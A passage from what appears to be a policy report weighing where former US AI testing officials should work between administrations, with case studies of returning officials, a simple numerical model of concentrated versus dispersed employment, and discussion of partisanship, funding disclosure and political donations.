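Seth Frotman's case is a better test because the organization he joined openly opposed the administration he had left. He was the student loan ombudsman at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices banks and lenders. He resigned on 27 August 2018 with a letter accusing the bureau's leaders of abandoning their duty to enforce the law, according to Stratford (2018), in *Top student loan official at consumer agency quits over Trump policies*. He then co-founded the Student Borrower Protection Center, a nonprofit that campaigned for tougher oversight of student lenders.

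Seth Frotman returned to the CFPB in the fall of 2021 as acting general counsel and senior adviser to the director (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces key leadership changes* (2021)). He stayed until 2025, eventually becoming general counsel, and oversaw the bureau's successful defense of its constitutionality in the Supreme Court (Columbia Law School's *Seth Frotman*). His public break with the first Trump administration plainly did not hurt him with Biden's and may well have helped.

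Frotman's return still took about nine months from Biden's inauguration, much longer than Cameron's. The most likely reason is that the bureau had no permanent director for most of that time. Frotman seems to have had to wait for one, even though his own appointment did not need a Senate vote. The Senate confirmed Rohit Chopra as director on 30 September, and he took office on 12 October. NASCUS's *Chopra takes CFPB reins; taps senior staff* (2021) describes the senior staff he installed that week as "full of former bureau workers". Reports of Frotman's appointment followed within about three weeks.

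Chopra also had his own reasons to want Frotman, who had succeeded him as the bureau's student loan ombudsman after Chopra became the first to hold the job. They would have known each other's work even if Frotman had spent the intervening three years at a law school.

The other appointments from that fall support the same conclusion. Eric Halperin, the new head of enforcement, had led a civil rights nonprofit and earlier worked for the Justice Department. Lorelei Salas, who took over supervision policy, had run New York City's consumer protection agency. Jean Chang, the acting chief operating officer, had been at the bureau since 2014 and stayed through the Trump years. Within a few weeks, Chopra filled his senior posts with people from an advocacy group, a legal nonprofit, a city government and the bureau itself.

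The bureau also shows what can go wrong when an administration wants its own people in career posts. In June 2021, current and former employees said Biden's team had a list of people it wanted to install and was pushing out career executives to make room. They described early retirement offers and investigations aimed at about half a dozen of the highest-ranked career staff (Government Executive, *Biden Employs Aggressive Strategy to Sideline Top Career Officials*, 2021). Most of the accusers were anonymous, but a bureau spokesperson declined to deny any of the allegations. Frotman returned months later, and nothing connects his appointment to the allegations.

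One employee, who had voted for Biden, told Government Executive about "getting ousted because I was hired by the previous people". If that is accurate, Biden's team wrongly inferred the employee's politics from the hiring date. Democrats, too, can code career staff as partisan, even without an outside employer to judge them by.

Republicans took up the complaint. Senator Pat Toomey wrote to the White House asking whether the administration had removed career officials to make way for "handpicked loyalists" (Senate Banking Committee's *Toomey Seeks Answers From White House on Reports of Senior Career Staff*). Tom Pahl, the bureau's deputy director under Trump, thought the transparent course would have been to add political appointees. He also admitted that his own side had asked candidates for top career posts carefully worded questions to make sure they would not openly rebel. A president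 who restores the AI testing office in 2029 would face the same choice between political and career posts. Putting returning officials in career posts could protect them better later, but hiring them for their politics would be illegal, and even suspicion of it would strengthen the claim that the office belonged to one party.

### Joseph Goffman's two returns

Joseph Goffman got one job at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as soon as Biden took office but waited three years for another. A lawyer who had helped write Obama's limits on power plant emissions, he ran Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law program for part of the first Trump administration. He returned to the EPA on the day of Biden's inauguration as the second-ranking political appointee in its air office, which he led because the top post was vacant.

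The top post required Senate confirmation. Biden nominated him for it in early 2022, and the Senate confirmed him on 31 January 2024 by 50 to 49. His opponents mostly objected to the emissions rules, which they said would close power plants and raise costs, and they hardly mentioned Harvard.

Goffman's university job did not slow his return to the agency, so an official doesn't need an aligned employer to be rehired quickly. The job also did not reduce opposition in the Senate, so a neutral employer doesn't necessarily protect a nominee whose record the other party dislikes. The delay in confirming him mattered less because he was already running the office. A new president could use the same arrangement at NIST, whose director needs Senate confirmation, by installing a trusted deputy while the nominee waited.

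### Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and the loan from Georgetown

The case closest to AI testing began at CSET, the Georgetown center that Open Philanthropy funded. Jason Matheny directed a research agency for the US intelligence services before founding the center in 2019. He joined Biden's White House in March 2021, about two months after the inauguration, and used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity.

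Only Matheny was returning to government, since Buchanan came as an academic. Buchanan's appointment is still useful evidence because it shows what a new administration gains when experts have been working in one place. Matheny knew exactly whom he wanted, and the loan let Buchanan join him without giving up his Georgetown professorship.

Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and that the federal government reimbursed it every month. Because taxpayers bore the cost, his loan to the government is less open to criticism than a fellowship in which a donor pays for someone to work in a government office, although both use the same law.

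The criticism came anyway, but slowly. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies that experts on such loans might be shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders. He named Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner applied the argument to Buchanan. It noted that he had helped design restrictions on advanced chip exports to China, that Anthropic later urged Trump to keep export controls in place, and that Moskovitz had invested early in the company.

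This chain is weak evidence of influence. Many people with no stake in Anthropic wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, and the company's letter came years after Buchanan took up the policy. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

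Not all the objections came from Republicans. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. His rule would also fit Buchanan's loan. It doesn't depend on party, so it would apply equally to an expert on loan from a conservative institute whose donors owned shares in an AI company.

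The connection to CSET therefore helped Matheny's team at the start and gave opponents an argument three to five years later. The funding behind the loan probably did more damage than the loan itself. An expert on loan from a state university could have started just as soon, and critics would have had more trouble tracing the funding to an investor.

### Returns from neutral employers

If an aligned employer speeds up rehiring, officials who took jobs with neutral employers should return to government more slowly. Goffman and two of Trump's 2025 appointees are counterexamples.

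Parker had worked at the health, homeland security and defense departments under presidents of both parties, after 26 years in the military. High Plains Journal's *Texas A&M veterinarian named head of Trump pandemic office* misstates his new title but confirms that he came from a university. He was in the White House within weeks of the inauguration. David Fotouhi spent all of Trump's first term at the EPA, finishing as acting general counsel, and then became a partner at Gibson Dunn, a large commercial law firm. Trump (2025) announced Fotouhi's return to the agency in a post before the new term began.

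| Official | Employer in between | Where they returned | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Cameron | Nuclear Threat Initiative | White House | Named before the inauguration |
| David Fotouhi | Gibson Dunn | EPA | Named before the inauguration |
| Joseph Goffman | Harvard | EPA | Inauguration day |
| Gerald Parker | Texas A&M University | White House | Within weeks |
| Jason Matheny | CSET | White House | About two months later |
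| Seth Frotman | Student Borrower Protection Center | CFPB | About nine months later |

The three who came from a university or law firm returned at least as fast as the three who came from nonprofits. The slowest, Frotman, came from the group most openly opposed to the previous administration, but his wait probably had more to do with Chopra's confirmation than with his employer. So the table isn't evidence that an aligned employer makes rehiring either quicker or slower.

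All six people in the table returned, so it cannot show whether the type of employer affects the chance of returning. If 20 officials left for aligned organizations and 80 for neutral ones, and ten from each group came back equally fast, a table of returns would show no difference between the groups, even though half of the first group and only an eighth of the second had returned. A proper test would start with everyone who left a particular office and record where they went and who returned. Nobody appears to have done this for the AI Safety Institute.

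Even a large difference between the two groups might not be due to the employer. Officials who are loyal to a party are more likely to join an organization close to it, and a president of that party is more likely to want them back. They might have returned at the same rate from an employer with no party ties. To separate the effect of the employer from that of loyalty, a researcher could compare people of the same rank from the same office who had worked equally hard for the party, and check whether those at aligned organizations still came back sooner.

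Earlier government service explains the six cases better than employers do. Cameron, Goffman and Frotman had all worked under Obama, and Fotouhi had worked for Trump, so the people hiring them already had good evidence of what they could do and how they behaved under pressure. A Democratic team in 2029 would have the same kind of evidence about Tabassi at Brookings or Buchanan at Johns Hopkins, and would learn little more about them if they worked at a more partisan organization.

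An aligned employer should help a junior engineer most. If she spent a year running tests at NIST, probably no one on a presidential transition team has heard of her, and the employer could introduce her to people who will be hiring. But all six people above were senior, and reporters rarely follow the careers of engineers.

### Trump's no-hire list

The same knowledge of where people have worked can also keep them out. In his *Truth Social Posts of January 15, 2025*, Trump asked his supporters not to send or recommend people who "worked with, or are endorsed by" Americans for Prosperity, the political group linked to the billionaire Charles Koch, or any of several individuals. These included his former vice president Mike Pence, his former national security adviser John Bolton, two of his former defense secretaries, and the Republicans Nikki Haley, Mitt Romney and Liz Cheney. He added anyone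 else suffering from "Trump Derangement Syndrome".

*Trump lists enemies whose ex-staffers he won't hire* (Bravender, 2025) describes the people on the list as Trump's political foes within his own party. Hardly any were Democrats, perhaps because he saw no need to tell his supporters not to recommend Democrats. Americans for Prosperity would count as aligned with the Republican Party by most measures, but Trump treated a connection to it as a reason for rejection. For a conservative expert who left the government in 2021, a job with a well-known Republican organization could therefore hurt the chances of being rehired more than a job at a university.

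Trump said his purpose was to save "time, money, and effort". Hiring teams use cues for the same reason, since checking for a name on a résumé takes less work than finding out what the person thinks. But this method rejects useful people along with disloyal ones. Trump's wording would cover an engineer who had once worked for Mark Esper's Defense Department, whether or not she had ever met him.

The list was a request to supporters with no legal force, and Trump had already made exceptions to its logic. Two months before publishing it, he had chosen Keith Kellogg, who had been Pence's national security adviser, as his envoy for the war in Ukraine. He had also chosen Michael Waltz as the first national security adviser of his new term, though Waltz had once advised Dick Cheney, who was also on the list. Both men had publicly supported Trump for years, which evidently mattered more than whom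 they had worked for.

The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep former Biden officials who joined the AI industry out of senior posts. If Democrats adopted that policy, working at Anthropic or OpenAI would hurt an official's chances with the party that first appointed her. Trump's advisers, meanwhile, regard Anthropic as a home for Democrats, and if the Washington Post is right, Burns lost his post under a Republican president because he had worked there. Both parties could therefore be reluctant to hire a former AISI official who works at Anthropic.

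## Weighing the two effects and choosing where to go

A former AI testing official who wants to serve again has to choose an employer without knowing who will win the next election. A job at an organization close to the Democrats may help her return quickly under a Democratic president. But if enough of her colleagues make the same choice, a later Republican president may be more willing to close the office they return to.

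### A model of two patterns

The two effects are easier to compare if both are measured in years of working capacity, where one year is the work a fully staffed testing office does in a year. The officials who left may gather in groups aligned with the Democrats, or they may disperse among universities, companies, state governments and think tanks of various kinds.

Suppose a friendly president takes office, one who wants both the testing and the people at the aligned groups. Officials who gathered at those groups return quickly and provide testing for 3.5 of the term's four years. Dispersed officials are harder to find and provide it for 2.5 years. There is then a 50% chance that the next president is hostile. A hostile president has an 80% chance of abolishing the office if its staff came from aligned groups and a 40% chance if they came from many places. If the office survives, it provides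 testing for all four years of the second term.

The gathered office therefore has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of closing, which leaves an average of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 years in the second term. The dispersed office has a 20% chance of closing, which leaves 3.2 years. If no friendly president comes, the gathered officials provide nothing, while the dispersed ones provide one year because a few of them are acceptable to almost any administration.

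| | Gathered | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| First term of a friendly president | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Second term, on average | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Eight-year total | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Total if no friendly president comes | 0 | 1 |

Gathering has the higher total under a friendly president, but only slightly, and it loses a full year if the friendly president never arrives. If *p* is the probability of a friendly president, gathering is better when

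5.9*p* > 5.7*p* + (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be more than about 83%. If only the first four years matter, the condition becomes 3.5*p* > 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*), and *p* need only be more than 50%.

Few people could honestly be 83% sure of the result of a presidential election two years away. The chance of a friendly president is also lower than the chance of a Democratic one, because a Democrat might follow the Revolving Door Project's advice and refuse to hire anyone from the AI industry. A Republican who wanted testing but distrusted the aligned groups wouldn't count as friendly here either, though she might well hire some of the dispersed officials.

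The choice between 83% and 50% depends on when the most important decisions about AI will come. Someone who expects them before 2033 has reason to care mostly about the first term. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, an essay on AI policy groups that courted the Trump administration, Leicht argues against planning for such a short period. Even if highly advanced AI arrives by 2028, he expects governments to face years of decisions about its use and its effects on jobs and the balance of power. He makes an exception if AI systems improve themselves so fast that policy stops mattering, but he considers this unlikely.

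### Which numbers matter

Every number in the model is a guess. The next table changes one of them, the chance that a hostile president abolishes the gathered office, and keeps the rest the same.

| Chance that a hostile president abolishes the gathered office | Eight-year total | Gathering is better if a friendly president is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.7 | 50% |
| 60% | 6.3 | 63% |
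| 80% | 5.9 | 83% |
| 90% | 5.7 | Never better |

At 40%, the hostile president treats both offices alike, so gathering doesn't hurt the office's chances. At 90%, the damage cancels the whole benefit of the faster start, and gathering wouldn't be the better choice even if the election result were certain.

The studies of agency survival and the layoffs of 2025 provide some evidence that a hostile president endangers an office. But those studies don't show how much of the danger comes from where the staff used to work, so the gap between 80% and 40% could be far too wide.

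There is even less evidence for the head start. Among the six officials this report compared, those who went to universities and law firms returned to government about as fast as those who went to nonprofits. This report assumes that gathering adds a full year of extra capacity in the first term. If it added less than about 0.8 years, gathering could never be the better choice. The one year of capacity that dispersed officials are assumed to provide without a friendly president is also a guess, though Paul Christiano's continued work under Trump suggests that the true figure is above zero.

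### One official's choice and the group's reputation

Even if dispersal were clearly better for the testing office, each official would have little reason to choose her job for that purpose. Suppose that 50 officials have left, and that the chance of a hostile president abolishing the office rises evenly from 40% if none of them joins an aligned group to 80% if all of them do. Each official who joins one then adds 0.8 percentage points. If there is a 50% chance that the next president is hostile, and abolition would lose the office four years of work, her choice loses it an average of 0.008 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.016 years, or about six days.

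She gets the salary, the colleagues and the research whatever the other 49 decide. Losing six days of a government office's work is minor compared with a job she may hold for years, and the whole country would share that loss with her. But if all 50 reason this way, the office loses 0.8 years. Economists call this a collective action problem, because choices that make sense for each person produce a result most of them would have preferred to avoid.

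The same difficulty affects political donations, although there individual and collective interests conflict, because each donor would rather have someone else take the career risk. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a LessWrong post by a technical researcher, starts with the worry that giving to one party's candidates can rule a person out of jobs under the other. If every AI safety expert gave to sympathetic politicians, few experts could serve in government, but if none did, the politicians who took up the cause would face hostile super PACs with little help.

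In reality, the 50 officials wouldn't all affect the group's reputation equally. A former director's move makes the news, while few people outside the field will hear about an engineer's. The collective problem is therefore strongest for junior staff, whose choices affect the office's reputation so little that they may as well take the job they want, and weakest for the best-known officials, whose own choices noticeably change how people see the office.

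### Can advocates keep the issue out of party politics?

These calculations assume that officials' choices affect how partisan their work looks. People who work on AI safety have disagreed about this assumption on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

Some contributors urge advocates not to take up a second cause. One asks readers to imagine an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit the Earth, testifies to Congress about it, and spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be right, but people will wonder how worried she really is about the asteroid, and those who disagree with her about zoning will have a reason to ignore her. The writer accepts that AI safety is political, since it involves asking governments to regulate rich companies, and advises advocates to drop only the politics that the cause doesn't need.

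This advice fits the experiments in which strong political posts lowered scientists' credibility. A former official also gives up very little by following it, because she can keep her job and her views on AI and say less in public about everything else. But Americans probably didn't divide over climate change because of how restrained climate scientists were in public. The research on news coverage suggests that well-known politicians divided them, and advocates can't control those politicians.

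Other contributors want more voices from both parties. They suggest finding Republican champions and giving conservatives their own reasons to care, such as national security. One argues that advocates should never have relied on an executive order, which by its nature has only one party's support, and should endorse only bills with sponsors from both.

People who hold this view can take encouragement from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah. He refused to back down on AI safety after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he campaigned against election spending by AI super PACs and technology billionaires. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he won his race for the state Senate in June and plans to keep working on AI. His win shows that a Republican can defy the administration on AI and still be elected, though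 one state race can't show that Republicans in Congress would be equally safe doing the same.

The main reply is that avoiding party politics means giving up a party's support. Some contributors point out that much major policy began as the project of one party. A party brings voters, money and staff, and even in opposition it can use investigations and state governments. An uncontroversial proposal may also get little attention. In the model, this is an argument for trying to get more done in the first term and accepting a greater risk in the second. The argument is more convincing for a law with millions of beneficiaries, as the survival of the Affordable Care Act suggests, than for a small testing office.

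A third view is that any prominent issue becomes partisan in a two-party system, whatever its advocates do. On this view, the best strategy is to keep AI safety from becoming too prominent and pass useful laws while few voters are paying attention. If this is right, dispersal doesn't protect the offices, and a hostile president would be 80% likely to abolish either office. The dispersed total would fall from 5.7 years to 4.9, and gathering would be better whenever a friendly president was more than 50% likely. So an official who thinks polarization is inevitable has more reason to join an aligned group than one who thinks it can be prevented.

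### Evidence from state legislatures

The best evidence that polarization isn't inevitable comes from *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), which surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. It concluded that the parties cooperated early on because of choices the laws' supporters made, not because of anything special about AI.

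When Colorado legislators debated how private insurers could use AI, they voted along party lines, as they often do on regulating business. A year later they considered limits on the use of facial recognition by schools and the police, and the Republicans split. Policing usually divides the parties too, but the bill's supporters had combined it with education, where party positions were less fixed. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", placing a new issue in the policy area where the politics are most favorable.

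In Idaho, the bail insurance industry helped write a law on software that judges use to decide whom to release before trial. More releases would have meant fewer customers, so the industry wanted the software regulated. The industry gave Republicans a business reason to support a law that civil liberties groups also wanted. Banks that fear AI-led cyberattacks might give them a similar reason to support model testing.

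The survey found large differences between the parties on some uses of AI and hardly any on others. Fifty-one percent of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. For personalized recommendations, such as those on social media, the figures were 53% and 48%. A former official who presents testing as a check on weapons risks will therefore face a different partisan response from one who presents it as a check on the police.

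The study also offers modest support for choosing a university. Legislators from both parties were willing to consult academics on narrow questions, including national security, and academics sometimes helped keep both parties involved. This happened most often when the law concerned the government's own use of AI, where companies had less at stake. Tests of private companies' most advanced models are a harder case.

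Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part in the survey. All four case studies concern bills that passed, so they can't show how often partisan conflict stopped other bills. Jacobson and colleagues also found that opportunities for cooperation were shrinking as companies' lobbying became more organized and legislators turned to stricter rules. Their results show that AI could avoid a partisan split while it was new, but not that it still can.

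*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a study in several countries, gives a different reason to doubt that a split is inevitable. Participants saw competing political arguments about the economic effects of AI and automation. The arguments changed their policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. AI might therefore become a prominent issue without dividing people as sharply as earlier economic shocks did. These arguments were about jobs and automation, though, and people might react differently to a dispute over catastrophic risk in which the president has taken a side.

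### Spreading out

If officials' choices matter, the simplest remedy is for them to go to many kinds of employers. This makes it harder to infer that the group as a whole is loyal to one party, but only if someone, perhaps a university, publishes a full record of where everyone went.

Prominent officials should usually take neutral jobs because they do the most to form the group's reputation. Like Beth Cameron and Joseph Goffman, they can also return to government quickly because of their earlier service. Junior officials, such as engineers, can join aligned groups, since they have more to gain from those jobs and do little harm to others by taking them.

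Former officials also need enough places to go if they are to disperse. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that AI safety has too few political organizations in Washington and that they mostly share one strategy. A small, closely connected group of organizations in the style of effective altruism is easy for opponents to identify and raise money against. He wants many separate organizations that can speak to different parts of both parties, and he would accept some open conflict between these organizations.

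Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft law that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in 2026. It would have given the federal testing office more money and authority and overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to the Public First network, ran advertisements attacking Trahan over the limits on state laws. Leicht says the advertisements ignored the draft's safety benefits. He admits he liked the draft, and supporters of state laws had good reason to oppose it. Still, a former testing official employed by that network would have found it awkward to argue for funding her old office.

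An organization's alliances, even those that have little to do with either party, can limit what its experts may say in public as much as its party ties can. Before accepting a job, an official could ask whether she would be free to publish results that embarrass her employer or testify for a compromise it opposes.

Leicht fairly presents the argument that concentrated effort may achieve more than many separate organizations. On this view, Democrats will probably lead on technology regulation and can't win without labor unions and child safety groups, so advocates should join one strong coalition instead of funding a dozen weak ones. He replies that money has limited value once a group has a good message and a few champions, and he cites the expensive defeat of Alex Bores in New York, though one primary is weak evidence for a general rule. But whichever side is right about campaigns, former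 officials have more to gain from a variety of organizations, because their value to a future government depends on both parties being willing to hire them.

### Employers with staff from both parties

An official can also look for an employer that hires from both parties. If senior Republicans work there, a Republican hiring team can ask them about her, and they can tell her how her work sounds to conservatives.

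It is less certain that this protects the employer's public image. Fox News' *Anthropic's political footprint emerges after Trump blacklisting* (2026) listed Anthropic employees who had worked for Democrats. They included the company's head of government affairs for North America, once an aide to Jay Inslee, and two people in policy communications who had worked for Chuck Schumer and the Biden campaign. Political experience is a qualification for these jobs, so these hires reveal little about the researchers who test models. A hostile report can also list the Democrats and leave out the Republicans.

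Republican hires would have to be as visible as the Democratic ones to change that impression. A company that employs a former Trump official in its legal department but has only Democrats speaking for it will still look Democratic. The Republican hires also need influence, because conservatives will quickly notice if the company hired them for show, and may think worse of it than if it had hired no Republicans.

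### Disclosure and conservative funding

Organizations that want to reach conservatives also have a funding problem, because much of the money for AI safety comes from donors whom conservatives distrust. Humans First, a group that campaigns for public influence over AI, is one example. It describes itself as nonpartisan, and one of its co-founders, Joe Allen, was a correspondent for *War Room*, the program hosted by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

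The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article from the right, reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First without publicizing where they worked. The center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The article calls Humans First a fake grassroots movement and a "censorship vehicle". It offers little evidence for the censorship charge, and it concedes that Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck might be genuinely worried about AI. Its complaint about the founders' employer is more damaging, because a reader can agree with it without accepting anything else in the article.

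Humans First would probably have faced criticism even if it had named its founders' employer on its first day, but it could have answered that it had hidden nothing. Disclosure works best early, before an opponent can present the funding as a discovery. Likewise, an official on a donor-funded fellowship should disclose the funding in her biography and in testimony to Congress, and should avoid government work in which the donor has a financial interest.

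Disclosure doesn't stop people from holding the funding against her. In *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, Lucas (2026) examined three groups advising Anthropic on how its AI system handles elections. Lucas drew attention to the left-leaning donors of one group, a center-right think tank, and also reported that another, at Vanderbilt University, had received grants from center-right organizations. Money from both sides may help with readers who check the funding, but the article's headline was about "left-leaning cash".

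This is also a problem for the proposal that AI safety donors should fund more right-of-center groups. Those groups would still give Republican experts places to work on testing, and a future Republican president could hire from them. Without them, dispersing officials mostly means sending them to employers that conservatives consider liberal to different degrees. If a large funder won't support conservative organizations, groups that depend on it also have a reason to keep their distance from conservatives.

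But a group that exists only because a liberal donor wanted a conservative voice will have little standing with conservatives once they find out. Donors would do better to support conservative organizations that already care about some part of the problem, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and leave them free to disagree about the rest. Conservative donors would be better still. Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become rich when their companies go public, and says some of those who care about safety are Republicans. These Republicans could fund conservative work on testing without anyone having to explain a Democratic donor's motives.

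### Abstaining from campaigns

Political donations are one of the few cues that an official controls completely. Donations to federal candidates are public, and hiring teams can search for them by name. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, passes on a warning from several people in AI governance that donations of under $10 have ruled applicants out of AI policy jobs. A $3 donation does almost nothing for a candidate but appears in the same public records as a large one. The post therefore suggests that people who wouldn't give more than $100 consider giving nothing.

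The evidence for the warning is mostly word of mouth. The LessWrong post *Considerations around career costs of political donations* draws on conversations with about seven people who worked in policy, and they disagreed about how cautious to be. According to the post, the government has traditionally ignored donations when filling civil service jobs, but the Trump administration has put unprecedented weight on loyalty even there. The post offers a points test for deciding who should hold back, designed so that few people would score high enough to need to.

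In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, a supporter of Bores argues that people greatly overestimate their chances of moving into government, especially within three years, and so refuse to donate for the sake of jobs they will never hold. This is a good objection for a typical programmer in San Francisco, but it applies much less to someone who has already tested models for the government and wants to do it again. For her, giving up donations for a few years is a small sacrifice to protect her chances of returning.

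Abstaining protects her own record more than the reputation of AI safety. Few voters will look up an engineer's donations, and a hiring team that finds none will still see where she worked. She could instead give to a politically active nonprofit, since the law doesn't generally require such groups to name their donors. The LessWrong post estimates that such a gift helps a candidate less than a fifth as much as a direct donation. A private gift would also fit poorly with a promise to disclose her political and financial ties.

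### Remedies that conceal real views

Some of these remedies would make people look less partisan than they are. An official who stops donating to Democrats still prefers them, and a liberal organization that describes its work as "America First" may have changed only how it describes itself. *The current AI strategic landscape*, another forum post, argues for a movement that includes everyone. The post nonetheless expresses "zero interest in pretending to be conservative" and no desire for conservatives to pretend to be leftists.

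Concealment may not work. One commenter on the LessWrong post suspected that carefully weighing how a donation would look is typical of Democrats, and that some people on the right would dislike this calculation more than the donation. Someone replied that Republican staff members are just as careful about their careers. That is probably true of ordinary hiring managers, but a president's political staff may be looking for open conviction.

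Leicht makes a stronger practical argument. He thinks Republican officials recognized it as insincere when groups that had long spoken in left-of-center terms suddenly adopted Republican slogans in 2025. The groups lost their reputation as fairly neutral experts and gained no allies. If Republicans had believed them, the groups would have lost the trust of Democrats, whom they would need again after the next election.

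Keeping quiet about a view is different from giving a false impression of it. A judge who doesn't put campaign signs on her lawn deceives nobody, because people know that judges have political opinions and expect them to keep those opinions out of court. An AI tester can likewise decline to make political donations, say nothing about immigration, and answer truthfully if a hiring official asks how she votes. She would deceive people if she claimed a loyalty she doesn't have or hid who is paying her.

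Leicht also describes groups that had always been closer to the Republicans but had presented themselves as natural allies of the Biden administration. When Trump returned, they could finally say what they thought, but Republicans had reason to suspect they were pretending again.
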